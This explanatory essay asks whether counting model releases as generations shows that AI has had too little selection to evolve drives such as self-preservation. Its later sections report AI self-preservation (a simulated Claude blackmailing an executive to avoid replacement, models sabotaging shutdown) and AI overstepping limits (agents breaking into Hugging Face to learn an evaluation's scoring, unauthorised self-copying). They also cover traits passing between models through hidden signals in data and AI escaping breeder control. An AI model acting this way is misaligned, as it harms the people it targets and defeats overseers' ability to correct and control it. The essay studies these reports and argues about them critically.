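# Counting generations instead of years when comparing AI models with biological evolution

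## What a generation is and why evolution is counted in them

Evolution by natural selection happens as organisms reproduce, so biologists often measure it in generations instead of years. In a century, a line of bacteria goes through many thousands of generations and a line of elephants perhaps four, so the bacteria evolve more.

AI models can be counted in the same way. Leading lines of models have had perhaps a dozen or two versions since 2018, while the major transitions in biological evolution, such as the origin of complex cells and of many-celled bodies, came after very many generations. If the two counts measure the same thing, AI has hardly begun to evolve. Whether they do depends on what a generation is and what it contributes to evolution.

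A large AI model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and making small changes to the parameters until its output improves. The developer then tests the model and releases it under a version name.

### What happens in one generation

A generation is one cycle in which parents reproduce or are copied, with some variation, and some of the offspring become the next parents. Generation time is the average calendar time between one generation and the next. A lineage is a sequence of ancestors and descendants, each inheriting from the one before.

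For bacteria, which reproduce by splitting in two, the generation time of a growing population is simply the time it takes to double. Animals that breed several times in a life are more awkward, since a mother's first and last litters may arrive years apart. Demographers then use the average age of parents at the birth of their offspring:

T = Σ x·l(x)·m(x) / Σ l(x)·m(x)

Here l(x) is the share of newborns that survive to age x, and m(x) is the average number of offspring an animal has at that age. Suppose females bear one litter at two and another of the same size at four, and half of the two-year-olds live to be four. Then T is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 2.7 years. Nobody has tables of these values for extinct animals, so the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used rough bounds in a 1949 paper, reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990): under a year for a small rodent,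 under ten years for any mammal no larger than a cow, and possibly centuries for corals that spread by cloning.

The peppered moth illustrates the three conditions selection needs in each generation. In Britain's industrial districts, a dark form of this moth largely replaced the pale one, and the zoologist Bernard Kettlewell traced the change at least partly to birds, which ate more of the pale moths. The moths varied in colour, they inherited their colour, and the dark ones left more offspring. Without any one of these conditions, the birds would not have changed the population's colouring. Haldane gives an example in which inheritance is missing. If only the heaviest 1 per cent of a pure line, a stock so inbred that its members are genetically alike, are allowed to breed, the next generation's weights are the same as before, because the heavy animals had no genetic difference to pass on.

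This is also why each round of selection needs a new generation. A bird that eats a pale moth changes the mix of colours among the surviving moths, but it doesn't make any moth darker. The survivors have to breed before the birds can select from a new set of moths, with new combinations of genes and the occasional new mutation. Further selection within the same brood can at best leave its single best member. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich argues in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001) that nothing of the past carries forward except what the present generation holds in its genes and bodies, and that evolution has no foresight, so describing it requires knowing or inferring what changes from one generation to the next.

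If one variant of a bacterium leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, or 1.1ⁿ over n generations. A variant that starts as one cell in a thousand therefore makes up half the population after about 73 generations, because 1.1⁷³ is roughly 1,000. The length of a generation is needed only to convert this result into years.

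### Cumulative selection

The spread of one variant is only one change, and a complicated structure such as an eye or a wing needs many changes that build on each other. This takes cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over generations, with each round starting from what the last one kept. Without it, the whole structure would have to arise at once by chance.

The British biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small computer program, described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), to show how much the two differ. The task is to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 capital letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A machine typing ten million random strings a second since the universe began, some 14 billion years ago, would have typed about 4 ×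 10²⁴ strings by now, or around one for every 3 × 10¹⁵ possibilities.

Dawkins's program also began with a random string, but it then made many copies with occasional errors, picked the copy closest to the target, and bred the next batch from that one. In the run that Dawkins printed, the string had 3 characters right at the start, 11 by generation 10, 20 by generation 20, and all of them at generation 43.

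All of the saving comes from keeping partial successes. Someone who guesses whole lines at random throws away a string with 27 correct characters as readily as a string with none. Someone who can keep each correct character needs at most 27 tries for each of the 28 places, or 756 in all. (The program did not lock correct letters in place, but always breeding from the best copy has much the same effect.)

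Dawkins himself pointed out that the example is misleading because the program compares every string with a distant target. Nothing in nature does that; organisms survive and reproduce, or fail to, under the conditions of the moment. The weasel program is closer to a breeder choosing which animals to mate. It also took only 43 generations to reach its target. The number of generations limits how many rounds of improvement a lineage can have had, but how much it improves also depends on how much each round can find and keep.

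### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have two common units for the speed of evolution, one based on years and the other on generations. Both go back to Haldane's 1949 paper. He suggested the name "darwin" for a change in size by a factor of e (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / time in millions of years

Logarithms express the change as a proportion, so a flea and an elephant can be compared on the same scale. Haldane applied this to two early fossil horses, *Hyracotherium* and *Mesohippus*. Between them, the height of one cusp on an upper molar rose from 4.67 to 8.36 millimetres in about 16 million years. The difference of the logarithms is 0.58, which gives a rate of 0.036 darwins, or an increase of 3.6 per cent per million years. He expected a rate of one darwin to be exceptional in nature, but estimated rates in the thousands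 of darwins for domesticated animals and plants.

Haldane was not sure that the year was the right unit, however. If the pace of evolution depended on mutation, he reasoned, years would do as well as generations, since natural radiation may set a minimum number of mutations per unit of calendar time. If it depended more on selection, then "the generation seems the more suitable unit of time". He also saw a case for measuring change against the standard deviation, which expresses how widely the members of a population differ from one another (in a typical population about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average). Those differences are the raw material that selection has to work with. Gingerich put the two suggestions together in a unit he named the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation:

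rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × number of generations)

where s is the standard deviation of the logged measurements. For the horse teeth s was about 0.055, so the cusp moved by some 10.6 standard deviations in those 16 million years. Haldane reckoned that each standard deviation took about half a million generations. In the newer unit the rate is about two millionths of a haldane.

Measuring evolution in generations instead of years can change which of two animals appears to have evolved faster. Haldane's typical rate for horse teeth was about 4 per cent per million years. His figures for sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, show an increase in length from 6 to 17 metres over 35 million years, or about 3 per cent per million years. Measured in years, the horses evolved faster.

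Haldane put the horse generation between two and eight years. At five years, the horse rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per generation. Nobody knows the generation time of a sauropod, but Haldane thought that large dinosaurs probably had considerably longer generations than horses. At ten years, the sauropod rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per generation. Counting in generations therefore reverses the order of the two rates if a sauropod generation was longer than about seven years. Because the horse rate is for teeth and the sauropod rate is for whole bodies, the example illustrates the arithmetic better than it shows which group evolved faster.

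Living mammals show the same reversal with less guesswork. *WDR75*, a study of a single mammalian gene, mentions in passing that rodents accumulate changes in their DNA two to three times as fast per year as primates. But if a mouse generation lasts half a year and a human generation 25 years, the primate line changes about twenty times as much per generation. Because such reversals are common, Frozen Evolution's *The most common units used to measure the rate of evolution*, from a textbook by the Czech biologist Jaroslav Flegr, advises giving rates in both units where possible.

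Measuring evolutionary rates per generation is often not possible. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* uses darwins throughout for practical reasons. A rate in haldanes requires a standard deviation, which many published studies leave out, and a generation time, which for fossil species usually has to be estimated from body size. If body size is the trait being studied, that estimate makes the calculation circular.

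When biologists can convert years to generations, they can compare animals whose generations differ widely in length. In *The maximum rate of mammal evolution*, Evans, Jones and colleagues (2012) examined how quickly mouse-sized mammals could evolve into elephant-sized ones. They found that land mammals needed at least 1.6 million generations for a hundredfold increase in mass and 10 million for a five-thousandfold increase. Whales needed about 5 million for the larger increase. The results would have been harder to interpret in years, because large animals tend to breed later than small ones, so the length of a generation changes as body size increases.

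### Twenty generations on the calendar

Twenty generations is near the top of the range for AI versions, but the time that many generations take varies widely among living things. In a common laboratory routine, an experimenter transfers one hundredth of a bacterial culture into fresh broth every day, and the bacteria grow back a hundredfold. That takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 is roughly 100), so twenty generations take about three days. Fruit flies in a warm laboratory need around two weeks per generation. For humans, *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses 25 years, the approximate median for humans and great apes, whose generation times range from 19 to 29 years.

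| Organism | Generation time | 20 generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bacteria | about 3.6 hours | about 3 days | about 410 years |
| Fruit flies | about 2 weeks | about 9 months | about 38,000 years |
| Humans | about 25 years | about 500 years | about 25 million years |

The 73 generations that the favoured bacterium needed in the earlier example would take eleven days at the generation time in the first row. A human variant that spread at the same pace per generation would need about 1,800 years.

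Gingerich also divides evolutionary time by generations. Changes over 2 to about 100 generations are microevolution, which people can observe in experiments or trace in historical records. Changes over hundreds to millions of generations are macroevolution, which is seen in fossils. Twenty generations therefore count as microevolution, whether they take three days or five centuries.

### Major transitions

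The biological side of the comparison with AI concerns major transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Following that book, biologists use the term for evolutionary changes in which formerly independent units come to reproduce as parts of a larger whole.

The type of complex cell found in every plant, animal and fungus began with such a change. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed an association that eventually became a single kind of cell. Descendants of the bacterium survive inside the cell as mitochondria, which supply it with energy. They have lost most of their genes and no longer reproduce on their own.

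Many-celled bodies are another example. Cells that once lived and divided independently became parts of an organism, and in most animals only the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm have descendants in the next body. The cells of a body are close relatives, and in Rainey's account the hard part is regulating their life cycle so that they reproduce as a group. The partners in the first complex cells, by contrast, were unrelated, and their reproductive interests had to be aligned.

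Once a transition is complete, variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction apply to the whole. Bodies differ, have offspring that resemble them, and leave different numbers of offspring. The whole therefore has its own generations, which are longer than those of its parts. About two dozen cell divisions separate a fertilised human egg from the egg cells of the woman who grows from it, and for a man's sperm the number can reach several hundred. Cell generations and human generations give very different totals for the same stretch of ancestry, so anyone counting them first has to decide whether the cell or the person is the unit that reproduces.

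## The view that AI has had too few generations

The simplest version of this view relies only on the number of model releases. A line of AI models has had no more generations than a flask of bacteria goes through in a few days, and nobody expects bacteria to become a new kind of organism that quickly. If a single complex instinct takes thousands of generations to evolve, AI models have had too few to develop one.

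The published argument closest to this view comes from Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, partly in joint work with Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen. Boudry holds that a drive such as self-preservation comes from a long run of unsupervised selection, in which systems spread because they succeed at getting copied and no human chooses among them. He argues that AI has not gone through a long run of such selection.

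Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are generations in a lineage, but counts rounds of one kind of selection, not model releases. People at OpenAI decided which models to build and release, so Boudry's total is zero, and another thousand releases made in the same way would not change it.

### Domesticated and feral evolution

Boudry and Friederich were answering *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, inherit features from earlier systems and leave unequal numbers of successors. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, he concluded that competition between companies and between armies should tend to produce selfish AI.

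Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development meets the conditions. They point out that dog breeding does too, yet it has produced meek and obedient animals. In almost any surroundings, a wild animal that stays alive and secures food leaves more offspring, so selection in the wild favours self-preservation generation after generation. Selection among dogs often works against it, because owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from breeding.

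For Boudry and Friederich the difference lies in who controls reproduction. If humans decide which animals breed, the animals are domesticated. If the animals escape and choose their own mates, they have gone feral, and unsupervised selection takes over again. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them roam about and find mates for themselves. AI models are fully domesticated, because developers decide which ones to train, copy and release. (A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army that selected AI systems for their skill at killing would control their reproduction completely.)

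The same test applies to automated searches, which can run for far more rounds than there are model releases. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites software agents and keeps an archive of the results. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its scores in coding tests that humans chose, so Boudry classes the whole process as breeding, which means that even a million rounds would add nothing to the generation count.

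Boudry and Friederich treat the difference between breeding and natural selection as a matter of degree. They borrow the idea of a Darwinian space, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith set out in 2009. Every evolving population occupies a point in this abstract space, and each dimension is a way in which evolution can be more or less like the textbook case. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether a small change in an organism makes only a small difference to its reproductive success. Empires are a marginal case because they compete and expand but don't have offspring, and so are most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

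AI development differs greatly from textbook biological evolution. Developers take ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can replace whole components at once, whereas organisms mostly change through small mutations and the reshuffling of genes. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people with some understanding of the systems choose which ones succeed.

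The large redesigns are a problem for the plain release count. If one release can contain far more change than one biological generation, twenty releases may amount to many more than twenty generations. Boudry's version avoids this problem because it doesn't count changes that humans selected, however large.

### How fast a variant spreads

Boudry is inconsistent about how many rounds of selection a drive would need. The *Brooms* essay refers to "thousands of generations of blind selection", while Boudry writes of "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction" in *What Does AI Want?*. Neither essay derives its figure, but the standard arithmetic of selection gives some idea of where such numbers could come from.

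The favoured bacterium in the earlier example left 10 per cent more descendants per generation than its rivals. Biologists call this proportional advantage the selection coefficient, s, so for the bacterium s was 0.1. ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* gives the general rule for organisms with a single set of genes, in terms of a variant's odds (the number of individuals that have it divided by the number that don't):

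odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ ≈ starting odds × e^(st)

The approximation on the right works when s is small. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has a variant with s = 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 99. By this approximation, the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, over twenty generations, and the variant's share rises to about 7 per cent. (The exact factor is 6.7, which gives 6.4 per cent.) More than nine tenths of the population still lacks the better variant.

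A new mutation starts from a single copy. To get from one copy in a population of N to all but one, the odds have to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N². Setting e^(st) equal to N² gives the formula in LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*:

t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of a million, a variant with a selective advantage of s = 0.1 takes about 276 generations to spread. Most new variants never get that far, because chance can wipe out even a useful variant while only a few individuals have it. ICTS derives Haldane's estimate that a new favourable mutation survives with a probability of only about 2s. At s = 0.1, roughly four out of five disappear, and the population has to wait for the mutation to happen again.

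A complicated drive presumably needs many changes. If ten of them had to spread one after another at s = 0.1, they would take about 2,800 generations, which fits Boudry's "thousands". At s = 0.001, each change would take nearly 28,000 generations, and 36 in a row would take about a million. These figures are only illustrative, since several variants can spread at the same time and nobody knows how many changes an instinct for self-preservation requires.

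*Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* recounts that naturalists in the early twentieth century had a similar doubt about natural selection. They reasoned that selection might not matter much if useful variants spread very slowly. Early mathematical models removed the doubt, because evolution has had enough time even for slow changes. But a line of AI models that began in 2018 has not had enough time for such changes.

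However, these results depend heavily on s. The table uses the exact formula, so it gives 290 generations for a 10 per cent advantage instead of the approximation's 276.

| Advantage per generation | Share after 20 generations, starting from 1% | Generations from one copy to nearly all of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (s = 0.01) | 1.2% | about 2,780 |
| 10% (s = 0.1) | 6.4% | 290 |
| 50% (s = 0.5) | 97% | 68 |
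| 100% (s = 1) | 99.99% | 40 |
| Tenfold (s = 9) | practically 100% | 12 |

A variant would have to leave about four times as many descendants as its rivals in every generation to spread from one copy through a population of a million in 20 generations.

Large advantages do occur in nature. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a monkey virus that carried a gene region from HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, experimenters gave the animal an antiviral drug. The amount of virus in its blood fell, then recovered as a resistant mutant spread. By week 16 the mutant made up about 65 per cent of the virus, and by week 20 all of it. The virus reproduces about once a day and had an effective population of about 150,000. If the mutant began as a single copy when treatment started, it became the majority in 28 generations, which implies an advantage of about 56 per cent per generation.

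Human selectors can make a variant spread even faster. In Dawkins's weasel program, the best copy was the only parent of the next batch, so its gains took over in a single generation. Developers do much the same when they replace an old model with a new one. The slow spread of variants is therefore poor support for the plain release count. It is more relevant to Boudry's argument, which concerns selection without a chooser, although such selection can also be quick when the pressure is strong enough, as it was with the macaque's virus.

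### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 the dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the last of whom helped name the major transitions, had warned in *Evolvable AI*, also published there, that AI could soon begin to evolve beyond human control. Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, condensed the *Brooms* essay and replied that the three had overstated how close the danger was.

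Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 broke out. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that selection in bats and other animals had shaped for hundreds of millions of years. Even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, he adds in the essay, it was only a few mutations away from one that had survived millions of generations in the wild, a history that AI systems lack.

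Genetic evidence supports the general point. MacLean, Lytras and colleagues (2021), in *Natural selection in the evolution of SARS-CoV-2 in bats*, analysed 133,741 genomes of the virus from the first eleven months of the pandemic, along with 69 genomes from its wider family. They found little sign that the virus had needed to adapt to humans, and clearer signs of adaptation among its ancestors in bats. They concluded that selection in bats had produced a generalist virus, able to infect other species as well. They did not test Boudry's figure of hundreds of millions of years.

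But selection in bats never favoured spreading among humans. The virus could spread among humans from the start, as a by-product of traits that had helped it elsewhere. A lineage that arrives in new surroundings with the right abilities can therefore become dangerous after almost no generations of selection there.

Population size also matters, and a count of generations leaves it out. In *Will there be a warning for the next pandemic?*, Lessler and Metcalf (2026) modelled a virus that needs five mutations before it can spread efficiently among people. They put the number of virus particles in the animal hosts at more than 10²⁰, against 10⁹ to 10¹² in the people it occasionally infects. If the mutations neither help nor harm the virus in animals, almost a tenth of the animal viruses will have at least three of the five by chance. A pandemic is then about 450 times more likely to start from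 one of those than from a virus that arrives with two or fewer and acquires the rest in people. In this version of the model, the enormous animal population supplies the mutations without any selection in animals.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, agree that the virus had evolved in the wild before it reached humans, and that evolvable AI systems "may just be at the first steps". They say that Boudry misread the comparison. People already knew how animal viruses reach humans, they argue, and stricter regulation could have closed off some of the routes. This is an argument for heeding warnings and has no bearing on generation counts. Nor does their appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. (Boudry's answer is that the principle ignores the benefits people lose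 when they hold a technology back.)

Müller and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. But systems that copy themselves with heritable variation could begin a run of unsupervised selection, and Boudry's count of generations would then start to rise from zero. At one copying cycle an hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years, so it matters a good deal which of Boudry's figures is closer to the truth.

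Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In a later letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest how to recognise when this is starting. They propose that assessors check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist, what produces variation, what rewards some variants over others, and what outside resources, such as cloud computers, the system can use.

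Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders can keep control. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This could happen with any release, so the number of generations makes no difference here. Boudry correctly replies that animal breeders worked from outward traits for thousands of years. But one of Boudry and Friederich's own examples is less reassuring, because bred varieties of potato have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

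### Traits that arrive without selection

Even if Boudry is right that AI has had no unsupervised selection at all, AI systems could still have dangerous traits from another source. Developers train language models on text by people who lied, schemed and feared death. These tendencies evolved in humans over a long time, but a model can pick up the patterns in training without having been selected for deceit. Human writing may thus be a source of dangerous traits in AI, somewhat as bats were a source of the coronavirus.

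In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, Boudry discusses a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude played an e-mail agent at a fictional company. Claude found evidence that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was simply continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. A reader of the Human Progress newsletter then cited tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive to stay alive.

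This is a reasonable distinction if the question is whether AI has evolved drives. Boudry points out that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A language model gains neither by deceiving someone. But blackmail by an AI system is no less harmful to the victim because the system has no stake in the outcome. Boudry largely grants this, and regards the role-play as reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's e-mail or bank account.

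In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* described their behaviour as functional self-preservation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. On either account, they did something dangerous without having gone through thousands of generations of unsupervised selection.

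Boudry and Friederich do not claim that AI is safe. They say their argument leaves open other ways deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe, and they set aside instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. Boudry rejects that idea elsewhere, arguing that developers can give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running. Whether this works depends on how developers build goals into AI systems, so counting generations cannot settle it.

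Traits learned from human text could also shorten the run of unsupervised selection that Boudry has in mind, if one ever began. Some systems would already be more prone to deceit or resistance to shutdown than others, so selection would not have to build these traits from nothing. If copies inherited the difference, the relevant number would be how many generations an existing variant needs to spread. In a population of a million, that is 290 generations for a variant with a 10 per cent advantage, or 40 for one that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals. Docility would carry over as well. A reader of the *Brooms* essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails, and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred.

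## The view that AI evolves faster than generation counts suggest

Some writers on evolution and AI think that counting generations understates how fast AI evolves. Living things need many generations to change, partly because their mutations are random and their genes do not pass on what they learn. A software developer can copy what one program has learned into the next and change the program on purpose, so a few generations of software might bring as much change as thousands of biological generations.

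### Acquired traits and deliberate design

Farmer and Belin (1990) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve on their own. They thought these organisms would evolve extremely fast because someone would consciously control at least part of their reproduction, making their evolution partly Lamarckian.

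The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin point out that culture does work this way. People teach others what they have learned, and they invent things deliberately instead of relying on chance. Farmer and Belin estimate that culture took humans to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

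Fifty thousand years is about 2,000 human generations. A single mutation with a 1 per cent advantage is calculated to need about 2,780 generations to spread through a population of a million. So culture changed human life enormously in less time than a modestly useful gene might take to spread. This is good evidence that Lamarckian change can be faster than a generation count suggests, although culture also depended on a brain that had already evolved over a far longer period.

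Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to extend this kind of inheritance from ideas to the organisms themselves. They imagined a giraffe that decides longer necks would be useful and engineers its offspring's genes to produce them. Humans would do this engineering for machines at first, much as car makers revise their blueprints, and the machines might later do it themselves.

Design improves on random mutation only if the designer can predict what a change will do. Farmer and Belin mention pigs that scientists had engineered to have more growth hormone, which improved the meat but gave the animals serious health problems. Such effects are hard to predict because genes affect one another, and Farmer and Belin considered this the main obstacle to engineering life. Developers of large AI models face a similar difficulty. They can change any of a model's billions of parameters, but they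 seldom know what a particular change would do, so they rely on training and testing.

### Generations that last minutes

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, emphasizes how short AI generations could become. He accepts that "the important ingredient is not absolute time, but the number of generations". But he suggests that once AI systems design their own successors, several generations could pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. A million generations in eighty years would mean a new one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every 2.5 seconds.

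Hendrycks gives these figures in a story he labels speculative. Models are released far more slowly than that. Twenty releases since 2018 average roughly one every five months, which is about the generation time of a mouse and about ten times that of a fruit fly.

Hendrycks also argues that evolution needs thousands of years to change a species drastically but could do the same to AIs in a year, because many iterations would fit into that year. He compares this with web browsers, which developed from simple viewers of static pages into programs like Google's Chrome within a few decades. Browser makers fix bugs every week and make larger changes from year to year. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it fell behind, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

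The main objection is that rapid change over calendar time does not show that many rounds of selection took place. Three large redesigns can alter a population of programs as much as three thousand small mutations. Browser engineers, for example, designed pop-up blockers deliberately rather than releasing thousands of random variants and waiting to see which ones survived. If the number of generations is what matters, as Hendrycks holds, then researchers have to count generations and cannot infer the number from how much changed in a year.

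The Price equation makes the objection more exact. Hendrycks cites this equation as the mathematical basis for applying natural selection outside biology. It divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait, such as a program's score on a test, and w is the number of successors each program leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δz is the change in z from a program to its successors. The first part, which uses the covariance of w and z, is the change from better programs leaving more successors. The second part is the average change in z between programs and their successors.

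Suppose one program scores 40 and another scores 60. If users make two copies of the better program and discard the other, the average rises from 50 to 60 entirely through selection. If an engineer instead gives each program one successor that scores ten points higher, the average also rises from 50 to 60, but without any selection. Anyone who sees only the averages cannot tell which happened.

The best defense of Hendrycks's conclusion is that it may not depend on many generations, since natural selection has no minimum number. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law while others tell theirs not to get caught. The less scrupulous agents have more options, so they tend to earn more, and competitors copy them. One or two rounds of copying could be enough, because people supplied both variants at the start.

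This reply works for traits that already exist in some systems, but not for complicated traits that need cumulative selection.

Very short generations also speed up selection less than their length suggests. Selection can act on a trait only after the trait has affected how many copies a system leaves. If a population copies itself every 2.5 seconds but a deception takes three months to produce a benefit, selection can favour the deceivers only through differences between whole families of copies over those three months. That allows only about four rounds of selection a year for that trait, however quickly the individual systems multiply.

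### The *Evolvable AI* paper

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought together the arguments about inheritance, design and speed. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. As The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains, reproductive success for an AI system might mean that people reuse it, train it further or deploy it more widely.

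Müller and his co-authors distinguish two settings in which this could happen, much as Boudry separates domesticated from feral evolution. In the breeder scenario, humans choose which systems reproduce. Researchers already do this when they use evolutionary methods to improve prompts, the written instructions people give to language models. Another project, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and thereby rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

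In the ecosystem scenario, nobody supervises selection. The biologist Tom Ray created a small version of such an ecosystem more than thirty years ago in Tierra, a simulated world where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Some programs became parasites, dropping their own copying instructions and using those of their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Ray had programmed none of this behaviour. But Tierra's programs changed through random mutation over many generations, so they are evidence of what unsupervised selection can produce, not of how AI might speed up evolution.

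Müller and colleagues worry that breeding could turn into the ecosystem scenario. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape, whereas farmers select for traits such as larger fruit or more milk, which don't help a plant or animal escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can evade that control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

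The paper describes several ways AI could evolve faster than by waiting for useful mutations. A system could store what it has learned in a form its copies inherit. Developers can already save improvements in adapters (small sets of extra parameters that modify a model), merge the parameters of two models, or start a new model from an old one's parameters. A language model might also identify an ability it lacks and search the internet for suitable code.

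Müller and colleagues compare this last possibility with horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. *A compendium of horizontal gene transfers in Metazoa* describes the three main ways bacteria do this. They can pass DNA to each other through a temporary bridge, take up loose DNA from their surroundings, or receive another bacterium's DNA from a virus. A bacterium that an antibiotic would normally kill can thus acquire a resistance gene from a neighbour. The gene may have taken a very long time to evolve, but the recipient gains a working function in a single step.

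According to *Regulatory features determine the evolutionary fate of laterally acquired genes in plants*, which genes move is random, and most genes transferred among bacteria and similar microbes are useless or harmful and soon disappear. The recipient also has to be able to switch the gene on and make a working protein from it. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) calls gene transfer a double-edged sword because foreign genes can disrupt the cell that receives them.

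An AI system that borrowed code might do better than a bacterium, because it could choose what to take and test it first. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) stresses that a language model could predict which functions would help it survive and replicate, then find them. But the paper presents this as a future possibility, and current self-improving systems mostly run in isolated test environments under human supervision.

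### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that AI evolves faster than life can mean at least three things, and each has a different effect on the generation count.

This view can mean that AI generations are short. If so, the generation remains the right unit, and AI reaches a given number of generations sooner. But a line of models with twenty releases has still gone through only twenty generations, however short they were.

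The view that AI evolves faster than generation counts suggest can mean that each AI generation brings more change than a biological one, so counting releases would understate how much AI has changed. But converting a release into a number of biological generations requires measuring how much change the release contains.

It can also mean that AI lineages acquire abilities that other lineages have already developed. This is a more serious problem for the count, because even a perfect record of every generation in a line of models would leave out the selection that produced those abilities elsewhere.

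### Borrowed adaptation

Language models learn from vast amounts of text written by people whose brains evolved over millions of years and who used languages and knowledge built up by earlier generations. A model trained on this text can draft a contract or comfort someone who is grieving, although none of its predecessors went through the long evolution that made humans able to do these things. Its generation count therefore understates the selection behind its abilities, just as the number of cell divisions since a bacterium picked up a resistance gene understates how long that gene took to evolve.

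*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, likens training on human text to Lamarckian inheritance, because the words and phrases people use often are common in the text and so become part of the model. The paper also draws a looser comparison with the Baldwin effect, in which animals first learn a useful behaviour and selection then favours those that learn it more easily, until the behaviour is close to an instinct. This process takes an animal lineage many generations, whereas a language model acquires the results of human learning in one round of training.

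Models can also pick up traits from one another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with "teacher" models that preferred a particular animal or tree. Each teacher produced 11,400 samples of unrelated computer code, and the researchers filtered out anything associated with the preference, such as the word "owl". Other models trained on the remaining code still acquired the preference. The teachers and the models that learned from them were versions of the same OpenAI model, so this is closer to a transfer between siblings than between unrelated bacteria, but it shows that a trait can spread between models without anyone choosing it or noticing it in the data.

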